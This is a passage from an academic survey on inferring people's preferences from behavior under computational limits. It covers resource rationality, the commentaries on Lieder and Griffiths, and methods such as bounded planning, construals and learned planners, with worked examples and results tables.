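Some evidence supports the assumption of resource rationality. In one series of experiments, people chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how likely each color was, but had to click to see what each bet paid for it. A computer program searched for the best strategies, counting the cost of each click, and found one that psychologists had not described. A person using this strategy checks what each bet pays for the most likely color and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use the strategy in the problems for which it is best, where the stakes are low and one color is much more likely than the others.

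This success is impressive because the theory predicted the strategy instead of explaining it after the fact. The strategy also affects what we can infer about preferences. If someone takes the second bet after two clicks, we can infer that its main payoff was good enough for her, but not that she prefers it to the bets she never looked at.

Other results are mixed. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, people gather more evidence than they should. Lieder and Griffiths report that in experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, but their steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. When many strategies are almost equally good, people gain little by adopting the best one. The 55% figure matters more to an observer, who has to know which strategy produced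 a choice before interpreting it.

### Choosing the limits to fit the behavior

The journal printed 25 commentaries with Lieder and Griffiths's article, along with their reply. Several commentators worried that researchers could explain almost anything by choosing suitable limits. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that the approach doesn't restrict what counts as a limit. Researchers may assume a shortage of time when they study decisions, a shortage of storage when they study memory, and a cap on how many factors a person considers when they study reasoning. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would rather use a single limit everywhere, on how much information the mind can carry.

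Lieder and Griffiths answer that the mind has different kinds of limits, such as limited time and limited memory. They say researchers should measure these limits independently or test them afterward, and should judge a model by how well it predicts behavior it was not built to explain. They admit that measuring the limits is still difficult.

The driver's case shows how much the choice matters. Recalling one morning is the best procedure in the table. But if she could also adopt the habit of always taking the main road, she would save seven minutes on average without thinking, a better result than any procedure in the table. Her 70% share is therefore resource-rational only if something prevents her from forming that habit, which is hard to believe of a road she drives every day.

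The form of a limit also matters. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out in their commentary that some models set a fixed cap on a mental resource, while others let people use more of it with a larger penalty. If the driver can never recall more than one morning, she will take the main road 70% of the time however much she cares about being on time. The observer then can't put an upper bound on how much she cares, because her failure to think harder no longer shows that she thought it not worthwhile. He could tell the two kinds of limit apart by raising the stakes, if he could be sure he had raised them.

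Psychologists usually know the payoffs, because they set them. An observer who infers preferences has to estimate the payoffs and the computational limits together. If recalling a morning takes the driver 30 seconds instead of 15, the same 70% share means the faster road is worth between 6 and 30 minutes to her. As with β in the Boltzmann model, her choices alone don't determine the scale of her preferences.

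### What the person is trying to get

Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who had earlier proposed a very similar method, accept the approach but argue in their commentary that it needs a theory of *subjective utility*, meaning what the person values. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, a program's score depends only on what happens in the world, but subtracting a penalty for thinking makes it also depend on what happens inside the person. Unless a theory restricts these inner penalties and rewards, researchers can adjust them freely, as they can the limits.

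Lieder and Griffiths strongly agree that the method needs such a theory. They add that their two definitions are consistent, because the value of a person's state of mind comes from the better decisions it lets her make later.

Resource rationality describes how a person would pursue a goal, but not which goals people tend to have. Psychologists can often work around this gap by paying people for correct answers. In preference inference, the gap is the whole problem, because the utility function is what the observer wants to find.

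How a machine should help the driver depends on why she limits her planning. Suppose she recalls only one past morning because thinking takes time. A machine that could check the traffic without taking up her time should do so and recommend the faster road, even though her own way of choosing made good use of her mind. But if she enjoys not having to plan, or likes choosing for herself, the same behavior reflects a preference the machine should respect. The formula subtracts a penalty in both cases, and the observer has to decide whether it belongs to her planner or to her reward function.

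### Errors that save no effort

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus deny that limited computation explains most human failings. They cite drunk drivers, people who died taking selfies and parachutists who forgot to pull the ripcord, none of whom saved enough effort to justify the risk. Davis and Marcus add that memory tricks can greatly improve what people remember, so ordinary forgetfulness can't be an unavoidable result of how the brain is built. They also say the theory doesn't explain why someone can recognize hundreds of faces from high school but forget where she parked three hours ago.

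Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good rule can fail badly in particular cases. Choosing how much to think is a hard problem, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes think too little or too much. The theory requires only that a person's rules do well on average in the environment the rules are adapted to. Memory may be adapted to problems that mattered during human evolution, such as navigating and dealing with other people, rather than to memorizing long numbers.

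The point about averages is correct, and a list of fatal mistakes can't refute the theory. But that point also makes the theory less useful to an observer, who often has to interpret a single choice. If a woman drives home drunk, the observer can't use the theory to tell whether she cares little about her safety or followed a rule that usually works well but failed this time. The explanation of memory also fits some examples better than others. It may account for faces and long numbers, but finding a parked car is a navigation problem.

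Some errors move beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence. In another commentary, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christians read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters proving the Bible a fraud. Those who did not believe the report kept their faith unchanged, while those who believed it became more convinced that Jesus was the son of God. Saving effort could explain why people adjusted their beliefs too little, but not why they adjusted them the wrong way. Lieder and Griffiths respond that other researchers have already given rational explanations of this kind of effect. Another possibility is that people defended the belief because it comforted them, in which case an observer would have to explain their reasoning partly by what they wanted.

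### A method or a claim about people

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev, another commentator, warned against confusing the method with a claim about people. A researcher who follows the five steps keeps revising the assumed limits until the model fits, so a good fit can't show that people are resource-rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities they have been told, and this may be because they decide well with a distorted impression of the probabilities or decide badly with an accurate one. Rahnev added that laboratory tasks are much simpler than real life, and that nobody could work out the best rule for a person without describing every environment that shaped her.

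He still thinks the method is useful, and compares it to studying a runner. Someone who has to run 1,000 meters will jog instead of sprinting, because she knows roughly what her body can do. She probably won't choose the ideal pace, but measuring how fast her muscles tire will still help explain the pace she chooses.

Lieder and Griffiths accept nearly all of this. They say they use optimality to search efficiently through possible explanations, and that their successes show only that optimality is useful for this. They also say they are not arguing that the human mind is resource-rational.

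This defense works for psychology, but it leaves the argument from tractability without its premise. A psychologist who starts from a false assumption can discover the error by comparing its predictions with the choices of people whose payoffs she knows. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can usually explain a failed prediction by changing the reward function, so he needs the assumption to be at least roughly true. His best option is to apply models that have already passed tests with known payoffs to decisions that closely resemble those in the tests. He then relies more on the evidence for each model than on the general principle.

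### Moving the hard problem to evolution

If evolution found good rules for people to use, it had to solve a problem of its own. Rich and colleagues define that problem precisely. It starts with a set of situations, the actions available, a score for how good each action is in each situation, and a collection of possible *cognitive architectures*, each of which chooses actions and has a cost. The task is to find an architecture C such that

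average score of C's actions ≥ v and cost of C ≤ d

where v is the lowest acceptable quality and d is the highest acceptable cost.

They proved that this problem is intractable for resource-rational architectures. A fast method for solving it would also solve an NP-hard puzzle in which one must choose triples from a collection so that every item appears exactly once. Their definition allows low standards as well as high ones, so the difficulty doesn't come from requiring perfection.

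The classical maximizer of expected utility is easy for evolution to find. A short program that tries every action and picks the best will work in any environment, so evolution wouldn't have to adapt it to this one. But nobody could run it in time. The less computation a person needs to make decisions, the harder her mind is to design.

Rich and colleagues argue that although evolution doesn't calculate or aim at anything, it is a random search, and random searches face the same limits as other tractable computation. They say that adding cultural evolution doesn't change this, and their argument seems to apply to individual learning as well.

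Like other results about NP-hardness, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the real world might be easier. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may make both thinking and evolution easier, but they note that this is not yet an explanation. The theorem means that natural selection and learning can't guarantee good rules in general, though it doesn't show that people's rules are bad. An observer therefore needs evidence about the kind of decision he is interpreting.

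The result also affects the observer, because predicting what a resource-rational person would do requires the same kind of search for the best rule for each candidate reward function. So far, programs that find such rules automatically have handled only laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

### Whose goals the mind serves

Even if people evolved excellent rules, those rules might not serve people's own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann object that explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems assumes that human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly false.

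Suppose a woman keeps eating cookies after she is full. A rule of eating sweet food while it lasts may have served her ancestors well when food was scarce. An observer who assumes the rule is the best means to her own ends will conclude that she wants to store energy for a famine. He is right about what the rule is good for, but he mistakes that for her preference.

The objection is strong against any version of resource rationality that relies on evolution alone. But Lieder and Griffiths also appeal to learning within a lifetime, and they cite evidence that people come closer to resource rationality as they gain experience of a new environment. A commuter who has tried different rules for choosing a road will tend to keep the ones that got her to work on time with little trouble. Because her own experience shaped these rules, they are much more likely than evolved ones to serve her goals.

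Learning works this way only if she makes a decision often enough and finds out how it went. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply to rare situations and to people who are still adapting. Few people choose a career or a pension often enough to learn a good rule from the results, yet knowing what someone wants matters a great deal in these decisions.

Even with frequent decisions, the rewards that drive learning may not be what a person wants. Someone may learn to check her phone every few minutes because it occasionally brings good news, and still wish she didn't. Lewis and Howes mention research on how to design rewards for a learner with limited abilities. The best rewards can differ from the designer's real objective, for instance by making the learner curious. If evolution shaped human feelings in a similar way, the pleasures that train people's habits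 exist partly because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Learning would then fit a person's habits to her pleasures, and the observer would still have to ask whether those pleasures are what she wants.

Finally, people copy many of their rules from one another. A driver who learned from a colleague how to choose a road may have a rule that suits the colleague's tastes better than her own.

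## Methods that infer preferences through a model of limited thinking

An observer can use what psychologists know about limited thinking without assuming that people make the best use of their minds. He picks a particular limit, such as how many steps ahead a person looks, and writes a program that simulates her. The program takes a reward function and a setting of the limit, and returns the probability of each thing she might do. He then looks for the combinations that make her actual behavior likely. By Bayes' rule,

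P(reward, limit | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward, limit) × P(reward, limit)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the last factor is how plausible he found each combination before he watched her.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) set the pattern for this work in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They simulated people who may have false beliefs and who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 feels like $3.44 and the $100 like $3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

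In their main example, a woman walks through a small town looking for lunch. Each restaurant gives her one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 afterward, while a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 6 both times. She starts five steps from the café and three steps from a donut store on the way to it. With k = 1, the café feels worth 1.9 to her and the donuts 1.3, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts feel worth 7 and the café, two steps farther on, feels worth 3.5, so she goes in for donuts.

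A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change of heart, while a *sophisticated* one does and takes a longer route to avoid the store. An observer who expects nearly optimal behavior can't easily explain the naive woman's walk, whichever food he thinks she prefers, because the donut chain has another branch closer to where she started. The sophisticated woman's detour is also ambiguous, since she may be avoiding temptation or may have been heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

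Evans and colleagues' program tried every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error on a grid of possible values. In one test it used three walks, two ending at the donut store and one at the café, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the woman preferred the café. A model that allowed only for random errors found a preference for donuts more likely and treated the café visit as an error. Fifty people who judged the same walks were almost evenly divided, with 54% saying she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that people tend to give little weight to the more frequent choice.

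People readily invoked temptation when they had reason to. After seeing the woman go straight to the café on two earlier days, 120 people rated temptation the most plausible of several explanations for the odd walks. Other participants, without this background, more often suggested a false belief or a liking for a particular branch. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, which requires the coincidence that the café is better than the donuts, but not so much better that she would walk past them.

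The woman was fictional, so there was no true preference to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as the standard and called for alternatives to it. Their simulated people also have all the computing power they need. Apart from random errors, they plan perfectly given their beliefs and discounting.

### Planning a little at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limited the planning itself. Their simulated person thinks for a while, acts on an incomplete plan, and thinks again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. While thinking, she explores possible situations one at a time and may give up after any of them. With the settings in their main tests, she explores about 38 on average. She chooses which situation to explore next by the rule

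P(explore s) ∝ exp(−(distance to s + estimated distance from s to the goal) / γ)

where a larger γ makes her search more random. This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it puts the randomness in her thinking. Once she has a plan, she follows it exactly.

Such a person's mistakes can reveal what she wants. In one task, she walks through a maze to collect a gem, and each key she finds opens one door and is then used up. Suppose she wants the blue gem and spends her first key on a door that brings her closer to it. She hasn't looked far enough ahead to see that she first needed two other keys, and now she can't reach the gem. An observer who knows that she plans only a little way ahead takes this move as strong evidence that she wants the blue gem, while an observer who expects nearly optimal behavior has trouble explaining why she would put her own goal out of reach.

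His program starts with a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with the start of a plan. After each move the person makes, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and drops those that have become very unlikely. It extends a guessed plan only when the person reaches its end.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with a Boltzmann-rational observer on four tasks. They also tested a Boltzmann observer with an unfair advantage, supplying in advance the situations the person would pass through so that it could concentrate its calculations on those. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the moves.

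| Task | Possible goals | Plans a little at a time | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking a computer network | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing on the gem and network tasks, mostly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When given advance knowledge, it beat the new method on every task. So at this stage the new method's advantage came from needing less computation, not from a more accurate model of the person. Its model seems to have helped earlier, since after a quarter of the moves the new method led even the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge on three of the four tasks. But the imperfect behavior in these tests came from the same kind of planner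 that the new method assumes.

They also asked eight people to guess goals from ten walks through the gem maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new method's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the participants' guesses, compared with 0.51 for the privileged Boltzmann observer. When the person in the maze turned back to fetch a second key, the participants and the new method revised their guesses about which gem she wanted. The Boltzmann observer didn't, because random errors can explain turning back. This is good evidence about how people interpret one another, though people's guesses can be wrong.

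### Measuring how much someone thinks

Some people think harder than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treated the amount of thinking as an unknown to infer along with the goal. If b is the number of steps for which a person thinks,

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action | reward, b)

where the sum runs over the possible amounts of thinking. In the example of the two routes, c was the share of mornings on which the shortcut came to mind. Here P(b) plays a similar part, but the search procedure determines which options come to mind after b steps. The model therefore predicts that a person will miss a good option more often when it is hard to find, even if it is no farther away. The Boltzmann formula can't predict this, since it depends only on how good each option is.

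Simulating every possible amount of thinking separately would take a long time. Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single 20-step simulation therefore also gives the answer after each earlier step.

They first tried the method on simulated people who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for the best of five exits from a maze. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the people's next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This Boltzmann model was a weak baseline. It valued each move by the best exit still reachable afterward, regardless of distance, and did no better than guessing among the four directions.

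Jacob and colleagues attribute their method's remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the rewards it inferred for the exits. So even with the right model of the planner and an accurate estimate of how far ahead each person searched, the method got people's preferences partly wrong.

For chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wants to win and inferred only how many positions a player examines before moving. They learned how people judge positions from about 6 million moves, then estimated the amount of thinking from another 75,000. The method predicted 44.2% of moves. A model without search predicted 42.1%, and the best earlier approach, which adjusts how far players rely on search instead of habit, predicted 43.8%. The gain is small, but the estimated amount of thinking rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as one would expect.

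### Planning with a simplified picture

People also save effort by leaving things out of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified picture a *construal* and propose that people choose the one with the highest value:

value of construal c = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the picture were complete, U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real world, and C(c) is the number of things in the picture. The theory is called *value-guided construal*.

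Suppose a woman wants to cross her living room, where a coffee table and a couch are in her way but a lamp isn't.

| What she pictures | How well her plan turns out | Number of things | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Couch | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Table | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Table and couch | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Table, couch and lamp | 10 | 3 | 7 |

She should picture the table and the couch and ignore the lamp. If everything at stake were worth a quarter as much to her, an empty picture would be best, with a value of 1, while no other picture would be worth more than 0.5. With the empty picture, she would bump into the furniture. What she overlooks therefore depends partly on what she wants. This approach applies resource rationality to the picture instead of the plan.

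To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth picturing according to the theory. In another experiment, 78 people saw two obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. Some of the mazes contained an obstacle that mattered for planning but lay far from the best path. The theory predicted people's memory for obstacles even after the researchers controlled for ten other influences, and removing the theory's predictions from their statistical model worsened its fit more than removing any of those influences.

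How people find a good simplified picture is an open question. Scoring every possible picture would require making a plan for each of the 128 combinations of seven obstacles, far more work than making one plan with all seven. The theory therefore describes what people's simplifications achieve but still lacks a tractable procedure for finding them.

### Inferring what someone overlooked

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) used construals to infer preferences. It describes a woman who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through buildings, which happen to be unlocked. If she doesn't realize she can get in that way, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

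Their simulations used three small grids. The grids had a pink goal for the bakery, a yellow goal for the restaurant, and blocks with openings that some people overlook. In the hard case, the person prefers pink but overlooks the openings. She goes to the pink goal in the one grid where she can reach it without using an opening, and to the yellow goal in the other two.

A simplified calculation shows how the observer can work out her preference. Suppose a person who thinks she can reach both goals goes to her favorite 90% of the time, and a person who thinks she can reach only one always goes to that one.

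| Notices the openings | Prefers | Probability of one pink and two yellow choices, as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yes | Yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| No | Pink | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| No | Yellow | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If the observer assumes that she notices the openings, he favors yellow by 9 to 1. If he starts by treating all four rows as equally likely, he favors pink by about 5 to 1. But if he starts by believing that more than about 92% of people notice the openings, he still favors yellow. His conclusion in favor of pink also depends on the grid in which overlooking the openings does no harm. With only the other two grids, he would favor yellow by 1.81 to 1.01.

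In the simulations, the model that inferred only rewards gave the wrong answer with high confidence in the hard case, while the model that inferred rewards and construals together gave the right one. The two models agreed in the other cases, where the person either noticed the openings or overlooked them without being kept from her favorite goal.

Rane and colleagues showed the same walks to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly said that the person preferred pink, and at least 98% answered correctly in each other case. Rane and colleagues had told them in the instructions that people always choose the goal they prefer if they think they can reach it, and that some people overlook the openings. The experiment therefore shows that most people can follow this reasoning once they know the rules, but it doesn't measure how often they would think of it themselves. Rane and colleagues acknowledge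 that people might overlook countless things in real situations, and that a fixed list like theirs would be far too short.

### Attention on the road

Habits also affect what people notice. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice, while someone from southern California may not. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, added such biases to value-guided construal:

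P(construal) ∝ exp(value of the construal + bias toward it)

Their observer knows what the driver wants and infers only her biases. For each possible construal, he calculates how likely the driver's route would be if she had planned with it. He then averages these likelihoods, weighting each by how likely she is to adopt that construal, and chooses the biases that make her routes most likely.

They tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid, where drivers lost 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. The estimates of the drivers' biases were good for ice and cones but much worse for parked cars, which were the most dangerous objects to ignore.

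This follows from the formula. Suppose that picturing an object subtracts 1 point from a driver's score and that a driver who ignores the object will certainly hit it. Picturing a cone is then worth 9 points. A driver with a bias of −5 pictures it 98% of the time, and one with a bias of −15 almost never does, so the observer can infer the bias from the driving. Picturing a parked car is worth 99 points, so even a driver with a bias of −50, the strongest in the test, practically always pictures it. Because all these drivers avoid parked cars, the observer can't tell them apart.

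This is harmless while the stakes stay the same. But her past driving won't help the observer predict how she would behave when ignoring a car matters less, such as in a slow parking lot.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer could explain a driver's behavior with an unusual reward function instead of a model of attention. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, and let the observer explain her routes with random errors, a different discount factor and a preference for driving on ice. The best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes never reached her destination.

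This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any behavior fits any preference, because the observer could adjust only a few numbers. A reward function that could assign any value to any action in any situation would have reproduced her driving. A poor fit can therefore be a sign that the observer's model omits a limit, but only if he has restricted what people might want.

To show that the method works in more realistic settings, the researchers used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. A program drove one car in each scene, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. From about 12 minutes of driving for each of 215 simulated drivers, the method reliably recovered three biases related to how other vehicles move. Each driver paid attention to only one vehicle per scene, chosen at the start. The researchers have not yet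 tested the method on human drivers or combined it with inferring rewards.

### Situations that reveal a person's limits

An observer who can choose the task may be able to measure a person's limits before inferring her preferences. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks measure these limits best. Their simulated people choose a path through a branching tree. Each position on the tree is worth between −4 and 4 points, and people can give up 1 point to see a position's value before they choose. Each person looks one, two or three steps ahead and remembers either the last two or the last five values seen, which makes six kinds of people.

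The researchers score a tree by its *expected information gain*, which is how much the observer's uncertainty about the person should fall after he watches her:

gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

In the smallest tree, all six kinds of people behave almost identically, and the observer identifies a person's kind correctly one time in six, which is no better than guessing. In a tree five levels deep, the observer is right 88% of the time. But deeper trees require more clicks, and for four of the six kinds of people, a tree with three levels gives the most information per click.

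Dubey and colleagues also report that the smallest tree perfectly identifies people with the shortest foresight and memory, and suggest that simple strategies are easy to recognize in simple tasks. But their figures fit better with an observer who learns nothing and always gives the same answer, since that observer would always be right about one kind of person and wrong about the other five.

These tasks could help with preference inference because the payoffs are known. An observer could measure how far ahead a person looks in the tree, then use the result to interpret her choices in situations where he doesn't know what she values. This assumes that she looks equally far ahead in the task and in those situations. The chess estimates are a reason to doubt this, because they changed with the opponent and the time available.

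### What the inference costs the observer

An observer who assumes that a person plans perfectly has to solve the person's whole planning problem again for every goal he considers. If he assumes that the person plans only a little, he can do less work too. In the gem maze, the ordinary Boltzmann observer needed 55 minutes of preparation, while the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed about three seconds. In the network task, the Boltzmann observer needed five hours and their method needed six minutes. But the Boltzmann observer was faster in the small taxi task, where a full solution is easy to compute.

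An observer may have reason to include computational limits in a model of people even if the limits don't describe people very accurately, because the model then takes less computation to use. That doesn't guarantee that it will infer the right preferences.

Simulating one person with less computation also doesn't reduce the number of possible goals. Suppose a woman is running errands, and the observer wants to know which of 20 shops she means to visit. There are 20 possibilities if she wants only one shop, but over a million if she may want any combination. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, addressed this problem for human observers, who often guess one another's goals in moments. Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning is NP-hard in general, so they used fixed-parameter analysis to look for features of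 a situation that would make the inference fast.

The construal methods also require a list of what the person might be picturing. In a traffic scene with 15 vehicles, she might attend to any of 32,768 sets of vehicles. Banerjee and colleagues considered only the 15 sets with a single vehicle. For each one, they hid the other vehicles from a driving program they had already trained, so they didn't have to solve a new planning problem.

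A newer approach uses an AI model to suggest goals to check. In Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling's *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot watches a person do a household task one to three times. A model trained on images and text proposes descriptions of the person's goal, written as short programs. A planner then scores each description by how sensible the person's actions would have been if that were the goal, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. In new scenes, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three than with methods that used similar models without the scoring. The observer no longer has to check every goal, but will miss any that the model never suggests.

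### Better predictions and better inferences

A model that predicts behavior well can still be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. Adding limits to a model can make this problem worse.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a general framework in which people may have biased beliefs and want to avoid the effort of complicated decisions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of it. A more general model can always fit a given record of choices at least as well as its special case, because the observer can turn off the extra features. But each extra feature also gives the observer another way to explain the same choice.

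Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, measured this trade-off. In one of their examples, retold here with desserts, a woman picks cake over pie, pie over fruit, and fruit over cake, and she picks cake when all three are on offer. No ranking explains all four choices on its own. She may like cake best, then pie, then fruit, and have overlooked the cake when only cake and fruit were on offer. Or she may like pie best, then fruit, then cake, and have overlooked the pie whenever cake was on offer, and the fruit too when all three were. Both explanations fit all four choices, but cake is her favorite in the first and her least favorite in the second.

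Akgün and Gerasimou then analyzed choices that real people had made among four or five options. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking. For the rest, models of limited attention explained more people than a rival theory in which people first make a shortlist. But these models would also have explained more sets of choices made at random, and they often allowed a very large number of explanations for the same person's choices. The researchers reduced the number by preferring explanations in which the person overlooks as little as possible, but usually more than one remained. They conclude that "perfect fit may come at the cost of poor identification."

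Testing whether these methods recover preferences better requires people whose goals the researchers know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which five people each completed 30 trials. After three quarters of the moves, the method identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks, compared with 74% and 91% for simulated people. The test didn't include a Boltzmann observer, so it can't show whether modeling limited planning helped.

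Jacob and colleagues made that comparison in a communication game. One player sees three colors and describes one of them, and the other has to work out which. A literal speaker would call a purple patch "purple." A speaker who considers how the listener will interpret her might call it "blue" if another patch is also purple. The limit is how many steps of this reasoning she does. The data came from nearly 47,000 rounds across 948 games between people, and the researchers knew which color each speaker had in mind.

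When they let the amount of reasoning vary with the players' skill, their method identified the color 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. When they let it vary with the difficulty of the round, their method scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. A model in which speakers did no such reasoning scored 83.3%. The inferred amounts of reasoning suggested that the weakest players spoke literally and the stronger ones did so only some of the time. But knowing this hardly helped to identify the color, because the words and the three colors were usually enough.

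## Learning the model of the person from data, or relying less on inferred preferences

According to the argument from tractability, computational limits should constrain the model of the person. But an observer might not need this constraint if he could learn how people think by watching them. He would also need it less if an AI system could serve people well without inferring much about their preferences.

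### Learning the planner from behavior

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers are modeled on the rounds of calculation that solve the Bellman equation, but training can change each round, so the network can learn to plan as badly as a particular person does. The observer can then infer that person's reward function by adjusting the one given to the network until the network's policy matches the person's.

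Any behavior fits any reward function if there are no limits on how the person might plan, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's reward function in some environments or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he couldn't define "the same way" formally, because a rule that plans differently on different maps is technically still a single planner. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules.

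The researchers tested the method on simulated people in random grids. Some people planned perfectly, and others discounted hyperbolically, misjudged how often their moves would succeed, or looked only a short way ahead. Each kind also had a version that made random errors, for twelve kinds in all. The observer saw 8,000 policies from one kind of person and inferred a reward function. The researchers scored him by how much reward the person would get if a perfect planner pursued that function. The table gives this score as a percentage of the most reward she could get.

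| Observer's planner | Average over all twelve kinds | Looks a short way ahead | Looks a short way ahead, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 77% | 91% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Learned from a nearly optimal starting point | 85–86% | 81–83% | 92% |
| Learned from a random starting point | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

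Learning the planner helped on average, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The researchers represented limited computation as looking only a short way ahead. For people with this limit who made no random errors, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect planning. The gains were largest for people who discounted hyperbolically and made random errors.

The network also had the drawback of only approximating planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning, the observer recovered 98% of the reward from people who planned perfectly, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation reduced performance more than learning improved it. This holds for people who make no random errors, but the exact calculation averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of people, and it recovered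 just 9% from people whose only fault was random error.

This approach replaces detailed assumptions about human limits with broader ones. The assumption that people plan almost optimally is least plausible for hard problems, where computational limits matter most. Knowing someone's rewards in advance is also difficult. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning of one. But two tickets are worth twice as much only to someone who values chances in proportion to their size, and the fourfold pattern suggests that many people don't.

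By the time of the interview, Shah was fairly confident that the larger plan behind the paper, inferring a reward function from behavior and then optimizing it perfectly, would not work. He said he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI. He imagined an assistant that would use many sources to learn what people want. If someone asked it to design a city, it might read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Watching people and inferring their goals would be a small part of this, though he thought AI systems would have to account for human biases at some point.

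### Good predictions from worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls in their grids and measured how well each method predicted people's moves. For people who planned perfectly, the best predictor was a network that started from a random point. It predicted 72% of their moves, but the rewards it inferred earned them less than 3% of the maximum. The exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of their moves. Several moves are often equally good, so an observer can know where someone wants to go without knowing their next move.

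Researchers can now predict human choices in many kinds of task with a single model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Centaur*, a language model further trained on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, each written out as text. For people whose choices it had not seen, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, while the psychologists' models gave them about 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well in some new situations, such as a game with three slot machines after training on games with two and with more than three.

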